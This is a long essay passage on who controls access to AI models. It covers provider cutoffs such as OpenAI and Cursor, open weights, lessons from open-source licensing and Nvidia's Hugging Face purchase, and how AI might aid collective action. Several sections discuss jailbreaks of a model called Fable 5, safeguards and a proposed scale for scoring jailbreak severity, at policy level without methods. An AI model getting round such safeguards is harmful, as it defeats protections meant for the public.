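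OpenAI said it would pull its models from Cursor because it couldn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, broke those terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models. OpenAI and SpaceX are also competitors, so OpenAI had a commercial motive too.

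Cursor was well placed to cope. Michael Truell, a co-founder, said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of its traffic, but that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Anthropic promised to increase the compute supporting Claude in Cursor. Cursor also had its own coding model, built on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, according to daily.dev, a site that summarises technical articles.

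Cursor's users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts and paid OpenAI directly. But this would not have worked for autocomplete, background agents and several other features (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*, 2026).

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, with stronger protections around how OpenAI's models and their outputs can be used.

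Most small users would find it harder to get such a result, because they have neither 76 days' notice nor a parent company as large as SpaceX. A takeover they couldn't influence put the programmers who relied on Cursor at risk, though they hadn't broken OpenAI's terms. Analysts had warned before the purchase that it might lead to restrictions like those that Windsurf, another coding tool, had faced.

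### How the cases compare

The Pentagon used its power as a customer after Anthropic refused, in February 2026, to supply a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the Defense Department and its partners could therefore no longer use Anthropic's products. Contractors with no part in the dispute lost access, even though Anthropic was willing to keep serving them.

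| Case | Lever | Notice | Duration | What users could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government and Fable 5 | Export controls | None | 19 days | Switch to Opus 4.8 or another provider; Anthropic negotiated |
| OpenAI and Cursor | Right to cancel after a change of ownership | 76 days, then an extension | Existing models never stopped | Use other models or their own OpenAI accounts; the owners negotiated |
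| Pentagon and Anthropic | Supply-chain designation | Followed a dispute over permitted uses | From February 2026 | Contractors could switch to another provider |
| OpenAI and GPT-5 | Planned retirement | Six months | Permanent | Switch to a newer model |
| Anthropic and AI researchers | Restrictions built into Fable 5 | None at first | Partly reversed | Complain publicly or use another model |

The damage from losing access depends largely on timing. Suppose a firm needs S days to move its work to another model and gets N days' notice. If S is larger than N, then:

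days without service = S − N

A firm that needs 60 days to move to another model could have done so within Cursor's 76 days' notice or OpenAI's usual six months. The Fable 5 order gave no notice, so the same firm would have had no service for all 19 days of the suspension. A firm that had already tested Opus 4.8 as a substitute might have lost only an hour. Users have little control over how much notice they get (N), but they can reduce the time they need to switch (S) by preparing.

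### What holding the weights changes

Someone who keeps a copy of Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop has much stronger protection. No provider can retire that copy, change its answers or close the user's account. A government would have to find the laptop to take the copy away. If the June order had covered a model that people had already downloaded, the Commerce Department might have stopped its developer from distributing more copies, but the existing copies would have kept working.

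Keeping a copy of a model protects access less when the model is very large, because few people own enough chips to run it. If a government forbids cloud companies to host Kimi K3, a household can keep the file but can't do anything useful with it. Large data centres are also hard to hide, so the strongest open models are easier to take away in practice than small ones.

So holding a model's weights gives people the most independence in tasks that need only one copy of the model, such as legal advice, where owning a lot of compute matters least. For tasks that need many copies, and for contests, most people would still have to rent chips, which the owner could withdraw.

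Holding the weights also doesn't guarantee updates. A user who finds a security flaw in an open model must fix it or wait for someone else to. People who build products on the model still need a way to reach customers. Suppose an activist group has built a safety app around a small open model. If an app store removes the app, members who already have it can usually keep using it, but new members may be unable to install it.

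A government can also make it illegal to use a model. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models. The police can't inspect every laptop, so many individuals would probably ignore a ban. A bank or hospital would be much more likely to obey, because it has auditors and could lose its licence. A ban might therefore stop schools, hospitals and companies from using open models without stopping determined criminals.

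### The case for revocable access

Once people have downloaded open weights, neither a government nor the developer can easily take them back, which makes flaws in the model hard to fix. Anthropic could put its new classifier in front of every Fable 5 user at once. If it had published the weights, anyone who wanted the old behaviour could have kept using the old copy or removed the safeguards by fine-tuning.

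A provider can also look for misuse and close the accounts responsible. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. It promises to start responding as soon as it confirms a very severe jailbreak, such as one that somebody is using to cause devastating damage to power grids. But keeping such records may endanger the dissidents Gladstein worries about.

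Banning revocable access would be a poor way to spread power, because revocable access may allow more people to use strong models. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people while admitting that someone would probably find a broad way around its safeguards eventually. It could justify that risk partly because it could repair the model or switch it off. A developer that could never correct a mistake might release weaker models or wait longer before releasing anything.

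A company's ability to refuse service can also restrain governments. When Anthropic refused to remove its guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon couldn't download Claude and remove them itself, as it could have with an open model of the same quality. But this works only if the company is willing to lose business, and a government may find another supplier with fewer objections.

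The main argument against revocable access is that whoever can stop misuse also decides what counts as misuse. Ng accuses Anthropic of having used safety arguments to hinder competitors when it restricted research on language models. He sits on the board of Amazon, a large AI company whose researchers reported the Fable 5 jailbreak. Safeguards can also block requests from the people they are meant to protect, such as a security team during an attack.

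An owner can benefit from the power to withdraw access without using it. A newspaper that relies on one company's model may hesitate to investigate that company. Even Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May, has reason to avoid offending the government. Bove writes that open hostility, and the risk of officials switching off its models at will, could obstruct its plans to go public.

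Revocable access is a serious problem for the idea that many small powers can check a large one, because people need their own AI most when they are in conflict with somebody powerful. If a small business is competing with a large one, the provider will usually sell to both. But if the conflict is with the provider, or with a government that can give the provider orders, the user may lose access. So revocable access is reasonably useful against ordinary economic power but unreliable against political or coercive power.

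Using the power to cut off access may eventually weaken it. Ng compares the June order with American restrictions on selling semiconductors to China, after which China put much more effort into making its own. He expects other countries to invest more in open models and other alternatives, though he admits that training a frontier model is hard and they may fail. A country that succeeds will be less exposed to the next order from Washington, but its citizens may then depend on a different government for access.

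### Making withdrawal less arbitrary

Much of the benefit of revocable access comes from quick repairs to specific faults. Rules could permit these repairs while limiting broad shutdowns that nobody has to justify, which pose the worst risks. Six months' notice is practical for planned changes, because OpenAI already gives it. Emergencies can't wait that long, so a law could let a government stop a model immediately for, say, seven days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. For Fable 5, that period would have ended on 19 June, and the judge could have examined secret evidence in private.

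The government should also have to give reasons that somebody else can test. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It has since proposed a way of scoring jailbreaks on four questions:

1. How much does the jailbreak add to what an attacker could do with existing tools?
2. How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How easily can somebody turn it into a real attack?
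4. How easily can others find or obtain it?

According to Anthropic, the jailbreak that Amazon found would score low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same things. With a common scale, officials would have to explain why they disagreed. But Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, many of which have a financial interest in closed models. Independent testers should have a say in the scores too.

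An appeal must be fast to be useful, because a company that can survive only two months without its main product gains little from winning in court after six months. Anthropic says it accepts the government's right to block unsafe releases through a clear process set out in law. The newsletter that carries Ng's letter expresses more doubt about government intervention, which it says could leave the public with only a few approved models, but it also says any intervention should follow a predictable process.

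Customers also need rights, since their interests may differ from the provider's. A large customer can negotiate contract terms for a change in its supplier's ownership, as analysts advised after SpaceX announced its option to buy Cursor. Small customers usually have to accept standard terms, so they would depend on general rules about notice, reasons for withdrawing access, and switching providers.

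A second provider helps a firm without waiting for a new law, but only if the same decision can't cut off both. Suppose each of two American providers has a 5% chance of cutting off a firm in a given year. If the two risks are unrelated, the firm has a 0.25% chance of losing both. But if 4 of those 5 percentage points come from government orders that would cover both companies, the chance of losing both is about 4%. Choosing providers in different countries reduces this shared risk, though a firm with strict data rules may not be able to do that.

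Switching also takes preparation. The National Law Review advises firms to check a substitute model against their own policies, their promises to customers and the rules of their industry before sending it any work. A tenants' association has less to check. It could use the best hosted model it can afford and keep a small open model on a laptop as a backup, after testing that the backup can read a lease and draft a reply to the landlord.

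## What happened when cloud and platform companies took up open-source software?

Open-source developers publish their source code, the text that programmers write, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for free. This gave small firms and volunteers tools they could never have paid for, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also built some of the world's most profitable businesses on the same tools.

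### Who profits when the product is free

The economist David Teece asked in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) why inventors often earn less from a product than their imitators do. One of his examples is EMI, a British company that brought out the CT scanner in the early 1970s and had left the business within about eight years. Competitors could copy the machine, and some already had the sales staff, training and repair services that hospitals wanted. Teece called these complementary assets and argued that when a product is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the ones that are hard to get.

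An open-source licence makes copying software free and legal, but who benefits most depends on how many companies can run it. Suppose a firm would pay up to $100 a month for a working database, and running one costs $40. If many companies offer to run it, the price falls towards $40 and the firm keeps most of the benefit. If only one company can run it, that company can charge almost $100 and keep most of the benefit itself, even though the code is still free.

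This also explains why profitable companies give products away. A free product raises demand for whatever they sell alongside it.

### Databases and search engines

The company MongoDB published its database under a licence that let cloud companies sell a hosted version without paying it. In October 2018 it replaced that licence with its own, the Server Side Public License. Anyone who sells the database as a service must now publish the other software that runs the service, such as tools for backup and monitoring. No large cloud company was likely to do that, so the clause in effect barred them from selling the database without a separate deal. The Open Source Initiative never approved the new licence as open source.

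Amazon responded three months later with DocumentDB, a database that accepts the same commands as an older version of MongoDB. Because Amazon had written the software itself, it owed MongoDB nothing.

Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, had a longer quarrel with Amazon. Amazon began selling Elasticsearch as a service in 2015, and Elastic sued in 2019 over Amazon's use of the name. In January 2021 Elastic announced that new versions would no longer be open source. Amazon took the last open-source version and developed it separately under the name OpenSearch. Programmers call this a fork, and an open-source licence always permits it.

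The company behind Redis, a very fast database that many websites use for temporary data, also changed its software's licence in March 2024. Eight days later, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software projects, announced a fork called Valkey. Amazon, Google and Oracle backed it.

HashiCorp's case differs because the rivals most affected were small firms. Its tool Terraform lets a company describe the servers and networks it wants in text files and then sets them up automatically. In August 2023 HashiCorp adopted a licence that allows ordinary use but forbids using the code in competing products. These firms, such as Spacelift and env0, sold services built around Terraform. They started a fork, OpenTofu, and took it to the Linux Foundation. Their combined pledges would pay for fewer than 20 full-time developers.

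| Software | Licence tightened | Rival version | Later development |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | October 2018 | Amazon DocumentDB, January 2019 | Microsoft published an open alternative in January 2025 |
| Elasticsearch | January 2021 | OpenSearch, April 2021 | Elastic added an open-source licence in August 2024 |
| Terraform | August 2023 | OpenTofu, September 2023 | IBM completed its purchase of HashiCorp in February 2025 |
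| Redis | March 2024 | Valkey, March 2024 | Redis added an open-source licence in May 2025 |

Elastic and Redis both explained their return to open-source licences partly by saying that the restriction had worked, because the cloud companies now maintained their own versions. Redis also admitted that it had damaged its relations with the programmers who used and improved its software. Both companies had an interest in presenting a retreat as a success. But neither restrictive licence appears to have taken the cloud companies' customers away, since those companies could afford to maintain the old code themselves.

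The smaller companies weren't ruined either. MongoDB's revenue passed $2 billion in its 2025 financial year, and about 70% of it came from Atlas, the hosting service it sells as a complement to its database software. MongoDB rents the computers for Atlas from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so these companies earn something even when a customer chooses Atlas over their own database services.

### Android

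Google kept control of Android through contracts rather than servers. It bought Android, then a small company, in 2005 and published the operating system's code in 2008. Phone makers could use the code for free, and Google earned money from the advertisements people saw when they searched on their phones. But Google never published the code for its own apps, including the Play Store, where people get most of their other apps. A phone without the Play Store was very hard to sell in Europe.

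The Court of Justice of the European Union describes three kinds of contract in Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026):

- To get the Play Store, a phone maker had to install Google Search and the Chrome browser as well.
- To install Google Search and the Play Store on any of its phones, it had to promise not to sell phones with versions of Android that Google had not approved.
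- To get a share of Google's advertising revenue, phone makers and mobile networks had to promise not to install a rival search service on an agreed range of devices.

The promise about unapproved versions took away much of the freedom the licence gave. Anyone could fork Android, but a manufacturer that sold even one model with a fork risked losing the Play Store on all its other models. In 2012 Acer cancelled the launch of a phone running Alibaba's Aliyun system. Alibaba said Google had threatened to end its cooperation with Acer, while Google regarded Aliyun as an incompatible version of Android.

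Huawei's experience shows how much Google's apps were worth. American trade restrictions cut the company off from them in 2019, and its phone sales outside China fell sharply even though it could still use Android's open-source code. Inside China, where Google's app store doesn't operate, manufacturers had been selling Android phones with their own stores for years. The open code made them independent of Google because they didn't need its apps.

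The European Commission fined Google about €4.34 billion in 2018 in an antitrust case over Android. In 2022 a lower court annulled the part of the decision about revenue sharing and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 2 July 2026. It accepted that people tend to stay with the apps already on their phones, and that Google had not shown that quality or users' preferences alone explained this behaviour. Google replied that the ruling ignored its investment in keeping Android open and free, and that it had changed its contracts in 2018, according to Business Standard's *Google loses EU top court battle over $4.7 bn Android antitrust fine*.

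The case took 13 years from the first complaint to the final ruling. When the lower court ruled in 2022, a lawyer for the complainants said phone makers could now open their devices to competition, according to EUbusiness. But in 2025 Google still handled about nine in ten web searches in Europe. The same issue has returned with AI. Business Standard reports that European regulators told Google earlier this year to remove technical barriers to rival AI assistants on Android.

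### Projects that no company controls

No single company is in charge of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, whereas Android, MongoDB and Terraform each had one in charge from the start. Thousands of people own the copyright in parts of Linux, so nobody can change its licence without their agreement. Most of them write it as part of a paid job. The Linux Foundation's 2017 report on the kernel, the core of the system, attributed only about 8% of changes to people known to be unpaid. But Intel, the largest contributor, made only about 13% of the changes, and Linus Torvalds, who started the project, still makes the final decision on what goes in.

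PostgreSQL, a database, has similar protection. Its contributors work for many firms, and no more than half of its core team may work for the same one. Amazon earns a great deal by hosting PostgreSQL, but it can't dictate what the next version will contain.

The evidence from the forks is more mixed. Valkey is open to anyone and has a neutral host, which is better for most users than a licence that one company can suddenly change. However, the cloud companies pay many of the people who work on it, which gives them a large say in what gets done. Widder and colleagues argue that companies have a well-practised way of capturing open projects: they set the standards, own the surrounding products and benefit from outsiders' unpaid work. This describes Android well but Linux badly. The difference seems to depend mainly on who holds the copyright and whether rival companies pay for the work, and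 less on how open the code is.

### What users gained

In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a Harvard Business School working paper, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou tried to estimate the monetary value of open-source software. They scanned data from companies' internal programs and nearly nine million websites to find which open-source packages were in use. They counted the lines of code in each package, used a standard formula to estimate how long a programmer would need to write them, and multiplied that time by average wages.

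Rewriting every widely used open-source package once would cost about $4.15 billion. If each firm had to write its own version of every package it used, the total would be about $8.8 trillion, and firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now. About 5% of the programmers created more than 96% of that $8.8 trillion in value.

If open-source software disappeared, most firms would buy a similar product from a company that had written it once, or do without. The $8.8 trillion estimate overstates their loss in that respect, but it also leaves out operating systems such as Linux, which makes it too low. Even if the true figure is a small fraction of $8.8 trillion, users have gained far more than the software cost to write, which is strong evidence that free access gives people a great deal of absolute power.

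It is no evidence about relative power, because Amazon's gains count in the total along with a corner shop's. Users' gains, hosts' profits and control over a project can end up with different people:

| Software | Who can use it | Who profits most | Who decides what comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Anyone, but Google's apps come with conditions | Google and the largest phone makers | Google |
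| Elasticsearch and OpenSearch | Anyone | Elastic and the cloud companies | Elastic for one, a foundation with strong Amazon influence for the other |
| Linux | Anyone | Cloud companies, and firms that sell support | Torvalds and maintainers from many rival firms |
| PostgreSQL | Anyone | Cloud companies and specialist consultancies | A core team from several firms |

Slater and Masiello (2023), in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from ‘Big Tech’?*, draw a similar lesson from Firefox, an open-source browser. It gave people a choice and pushed other browsers to improve, but most people still use one of a few browsers from large companies. Both writers used to work on Google's public policy, and they think AI markets may likewise concentrate around the services that go with open models.

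### How far the comparison holds for AI

Hosting is scarcer for large models than it was for databases. A small firm that disliked Amazon's prices could run PostgreSQL on its own cheap server. It can't do that with Kimi K3, which needs about 24 H100 GPUs. Companies that own the hardware should therefore have a stronger position in AI than they had in databases, at least for the largest models.

On the other hand, customers can change hosts more easily with open models than with databases. Moving a large database means moving all its data and testing every program that relies on it. A host of open models usually stores much less for its customers. If another host offers the same weights, a customer may only have to change an address and a password in its software. This advantage lasts only while there are enough chips for several hosts to compete.

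The comparison between software and AI models is weakest for forking. Fewer than 20 full-time developers could keep OpenTofu going, and the last open version of Redis gave Valkey a complete starting point. The last open version of a model is also complete, but its users can't improve it in the same way. Slater and Masiello point out that programmers can edit any line of open-source code, whereas people who build on a trained model are stuck with many of the choices its developer made in training. Fine-tuning can add skills or change the model's style, but it won't turn a two-year-old model into a frontier one.

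Volunteers trained a new base model, BLOOM, in 2022, in a run that took 117 days and used a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. But a new frontier model would cost hundreds of times as much, by Konwinski's estimate. So a company that trains large models has much less reason to fear the threat that helped bring Elastic and Redis back to open licences, which was that users would take the code and carry on without them. Programmers could not carry out that threat on their own, though a group of cloud companies or governments still could.

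A database that nobody maintains becomes dangerous because attackers keep finding flaws that nobody repairs. An abandoned model is better in one respect, because its weights are a file of numbers that will work as well in ten years as they do today if the settings are the same. The program that runs the weights does need maintenance, but volunteers can do it because it is ordinary software. An old model would not know about recent changes in the law, though, unless somebody supplied them.

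### Licences and the resale of models

Developers of open models have the same problem with cloud companies that MongoDB had. Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model and expects to sell 100 million units of output that each cost $1 to compute. It has to charge $2 per unit to break even. A cloud company that downloads the weights didn't pay for the training, so it can charge $1.10 and make a profit. The developer then has to recover the $100 million some other way.

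Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which Meta could refuse. Zuckerberg told investors that summer that companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google should pay Meta part of the revenue if they resold Llama. A court filing made public in 2025 showed that Meta shared revenue with some of the companies that hosted it. Widder and colleagues note that the Open Source Initiative said Llama 2 was not open source.

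Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was less demanding. It required products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently.

User limits like these seem more likely to help pay for open models than to hold back the largest companies. They bind only those companies, and a licence could in principle make a model free to everyone except the hyperscalers. But a company with 700 million users can usually afford to train its own model, as Amazon could afford to write its own database. If the hyperscalers couldn't host the model, many small users would lose the cheapest way to run it. HashiCorp's licence also shows that a clause against competitors can hurt small firms most.

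### Why Meta and Nvidia give models away

In an open letter of July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg gave Meta's reasons for releasing Llama. He wrote that the release didn't undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to models wasn't its business. Meta had suffered from Apple's control over what iPhone apps could do and didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. It also expected outsiders to improve the tools around its models, as had happened with the data-centre designs it had published.

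Meta's scarce complement is its audience. Roughly 3.5 billion people use its platforms each day, about 43% of the world's population, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. Releasing free models doesn't shrink that audience, but it lowers what Anthropic and OpenAI can charge. This gives Meta a real motive to release them, though not a very dependable one. Nothing obliged Meta to continue, as the long gap in Llama updates showed.

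Nvidia is even more open about its motive. In its annual review, NVIDIA (2026) tells shareholders that as developers build with open models, "demand for AI infrastructure grows". Its data-centre business brought in $194 billion of its $216 billion revenue in fiscal 2026. *Business*, a chapter of NVIDIA's annual filing, says the company has been releasing its own open models faster "in support of market development". Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, counts more than 500 of them.

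Open models also give Nvidia more customers by spreading demand beyond a handful of leading developers, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. If only three companies had models worth running, those three could bargain hard with Nvidia. Some of its largest buyers, including Google, design their own chips. Nvidia also supports developers of closed models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and has invested nearly $50 billion in AI laboratories, according to Fortune (2026).

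Small users need both free models and cheap chips, and Nvidia is therefore a powerful ally only on the models. It gains when strong models are free and when chips are expensive, so it has little reason to want cheaper chips. It will probably keep supporting open releases for as long as they help sell chips.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, writes that more than 18 million people use the platform to share over 3 million models, and that more than 200,000 companies use it to find, test and adapt them. Nvidia already sells most of the chips for open models, and the purchase would also give it ownership of the main place where people get those models.

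Nvidia has promised not to use this position the way Google used the Play Store. Huang says that Hugging Face will accept models from every developer and keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds, and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips to build on it or deploy through it. *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), published by Inside the Suits, a site that tracks executives' promises, reports that Nvidia's filing with the American stock-market regulator contains the commitments on openness and rival chips. The promise not to require Nvidia's chips comes only from Huang.

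These promises rule out a ban on competitors' chips, but Nvidia could gain a lot without one. Commenters quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) suggested that it could make models on the site run fastest on its own hardware. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out that Nvidia will also see before its rivals which models and datasets are becoming popular. The Android case suggests that default settings matter a great deal, because people tend to keep them. If a button on a model's page starts an Nvidia server, many users will never look for an alternative.

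Still, Nvidia would have much less power over users than Google had over phone makers. Anyone can copy an open model to another hosting site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. A phone maker that lost the Play Store lost access to most apps, while a developer who left Hugging Face would mainly lose a familiar website and an audience. Nvidia also has a reason to treat developers well, since driving them away would damage the market for its chips. That reason would weaken if a competitor's chips became as good as Nvidia's, because Nvidia would then gain more by steering developers towards its own.

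The US Justice Department has been asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV in late October. The questions are part of a longer investigation into Nvidia's conduct, which began under President Biden and may lead to nothing. Officials have also looked at Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep that software open too, so its treatment of SchedMD's users is an early indication of whether it will keep such promises.

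Huang resigned as chief executive on 11 November, and the board announced on 23 November that it would reinstate him. He had promised that nobody would need Nvidia's chips, but for those 12 days he had no post at the company. President Trump and Vice-President Vance intervened in the decision to reinstate him, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models, according to people cited by The Straits Times. Midway through his absence, Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reported that Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Inside the Suits proposes a sensible check for a year after completion: whether people can still upload, download and run a model built for AMD's or Intel's chips on equal terms.

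## Can many small users with AI act together?

A tenant can use a small model on her laptop to answer an eviction notice, but she needs the other tenants to bring down the rent of a whole estate. The case for wide access assumes that many users, each with a little power, will work toward roughly the same goals. Economists have doubted since the 1960s that large groups readily do this, even when every member would gain.

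### Why a large group may do nothing

Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the classic explanation of why people with a shared interest often fail to act together. When a group wins lower rent or cleaner air, the members who did nothing benefit too. A rational, self-interested member would therefore rather leave the work to others, which economists call free riding, and if every member reasons this way, no one acts.

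Suppose a landlord plans to raise the rent of 1,000 tenants by $600 a year each. A successful legal challenge would save them $600,000 in total. Each tenant who takes part spends a day finding documents and filling in forms, which costs her $100 in lost time and adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of winning. If all 1,000 take part, they are certain to win and each ends up $500 better off. But one tenant's day adds only $600 to the group's expected savings, and her share of that is 60 cents, so she can expect to lose $99.40 by taking part, whatever the others do.

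Her net gain from taking part can be written as:

net gain = s × g − c − r + b

Here g is what her effort adds to the group's expected gain, s is her share of it, and c is what she gives up to take part. The term r is the expected harm from reprisals, and b is any benefit that goes only to those who take part.

Small groups can act together much more easily. If five landlords share the same $600,000 stake equally, each stands to gain $120,000. If a lawyer offers to win the case for $50,000, any one of them would profit even after paying the whole fee. Olson calls this a "privileged" group and expects it to get what it wants, perhaps without organising at all. A large group must also pay to organise itself, which means reaching its members, getting them to agree and hiring staff, and nobody wants to pay for that either.

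Olson's remedy is a "selective incentive", a reward for those who help or a penalty for those who don't. He concluded that most trade unions need some form of compulsory membership to survive.

People vote, donate and demonstrate even when their own effort will almost certainly change nothing, so self-interest can't fully explain why they act. Olson considered his theory of little use for religious and philanthropic groups. The theory probably fits a rent dispute better than a movement whose members are willing to go to prison for it.

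### What AI changes in the sum

If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks for its user) finds the documents and fills in the forms, the tenant's cost of taking part might fall from $100 to 50 cents. In the table, the landlord may also retaliate by refusing to renew ten participants' leases, which would cost each of them $5,000. With 1,000 participants, each faces a 1% risk, or an expected loss of $50.

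| Situation | Her share of the gain | Cost of taking part | Expected reprisal | Members-only benefit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $0.60 | $100 | $0 | $0 | −$99.40 |
| An agent does the paperwork | $0.60 | $0.50 | $0 | $0 | +$0.10 |
| The landlord retaliates | $0.60 | $0.50 | $50 | $0 | −$49.90 |
| The association also rewards members | $0.60 | $0.50 | $50 | $60 | +$10.10 |

The cheap agent turns a large loss into a gain of ten cents, which would motivate few people to act. It doesn't change her share, which depends on the number of tenants. It also doesn't make the landlord less vindictive, and his own AI may help him find out who took part.

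AI would help more with the organising and with the reward in the last row. An association could use it to write to every tenant in their own language, answer questions at any hour and track who has sent in their papers. The association could then reserve a service worth $60, such as help recovering deposits, for those who had. AI is also good at improving information, and Olson wrote that, apart from improving information, he knew of no group that had done much to make individual contributions more noticeable.

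### Knowing that the others know

The expected loss of $50 per tenant from reprisals assumes that all 1,000 join. If only 20 do, the landlord's ten victims are half of them, and the expected loss rises to $2,500 each. With m participants it is $50,000 divided by m, so on the figures in the last row, a tenant gains by joining only if at least 832 take part. Each tenant has to guess what the others will do while they are guessing about her. All 1,000 could therefore have the same excellent model and want the same thing, and still not act.

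Many small users lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each tenant in a building can learn from a private letter that a rent increase is unlawful. At a tenants' meeting, she also learns that her neighbours know, and that they know she does. A conversation with a chatbot is more like the letter, so wide access to AI can leave people well informed but unaware of what others know.

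Agents could help by collecting conditional pledges, in which a tenant promises to take part if at least 831 others do. That would remove much of the fear of acting with too few others. Olson considered a scheme of mass pledges and thought it would fail, because someone who expects enough pledges from others has no reason to add her own. Requiring a pledge from every member would let each one demand payment for hers. In the tenants' case, the members-only reward gives each tenant a reason to pledge even if she expects enough others to do so. Crowdfunding sites have used conditional pledges for years without AI, though, so tenants could have used the idea long before agents existed.

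China's censors seem to consider gatherings more dangerous than complaints. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could remove them, and checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. They collected 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analyzed a random sample of about 127,000 more closely. On average, censors removed about 13% of posts, mostly within a day.

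The researchers then identified 87 bursts of discussion and traced each to an event. They compared the share of posts that censors removed during a burst with the share removed on the same topic at other times. The share was 27 percentage points higher during the burst when the event involved protest or could bring people together. It was one point lower for government policies and four points lower for other news.

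During events of the first kind, censors removed posts that supported the government as well as posts that attacked it. They also suppressed a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had sent people rushing to buy salt. One environmental campaigner had the central government's support, but a local website deleted every post in his favour, probably because he had a record of organising people.

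King and colleagues later ran field experiments. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2013), they posted their own messages and set up a Chinese social media site, and the authorities told them what to remove from it. Other scholars dispute how far the conclusion goes. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts it with the view that the Communist Party bans news that threatens its legitimacy, and Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, re-examine the claim that silencing dissent is secondary. The evidence that China heavily censors collective action is stronger than the evidence that it tolerates everything else.

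This evidence comes from a real state, so it counts for more here than most laboratory results. It shows what the censors removed, but it can't show whether any protest failed as a result. It also leaves out self-censorship, automatic blocking of banned words, and arrests. In 2011 people did most of the reading, with up to 1,000 censors at a single website. A government with enough compute could now use models for much of that work.

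### Quick to gather, slow to decide

Even after a group assembles, it may be unable to do anything further. For her book *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci studied protests organised through social media, including those in Cairo in 2011 and Istanbul in 2013. These movements could fill a square within days, without the leaders and committees that earlier movements had to build first. But many of them then couldn't change tactics or settle on demands, and when a government offered to talk, nobody had clear authority to speak for the crowd.

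Tufekci contrasts protests organised online with the American civil rights movement, whose March on Washington in 1963 took months of preparation by people with years of practice in making decisions together. A government looking at that crowd could infer that its organisers were able to do a great deal more. A crowd of the same size is now weaker evidence of that ability, because it is easier to gather. Her evidence comes from case studies, which can't separate the effects of weak organisation from those of tear gas and determined governments. Still, her argument suggests that if AI agents do all the routine work of organising a group of tenants, the tenants may never find out which of their neighbours they trust to negotiate.

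### Finding words that a group accepts

AI might help with the deciding as well. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system built at Google DeepMind in experiments with 5,734 British adults. They call it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and it works with small groups, usually of five:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
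2. One model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them.
3. The system holds a simulated election with those predictions and shows the group the leading drafts.
4. The members rank these and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system revises the statement, and the members vote again.

In 75 groups, the researchers compared the machine's statements with those of a participant trained as a mediator and promised a bonus for winning. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. In the main experiments, one side's lead over the other within a group grew by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read one another's opinions moved no closer together.

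People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, but their views had a weight of about 36% in the revised statements, so majorities didn't simply override them. The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Opinion shifted in a common direction on five of nine questions, but didn't shift on Brexit. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%.

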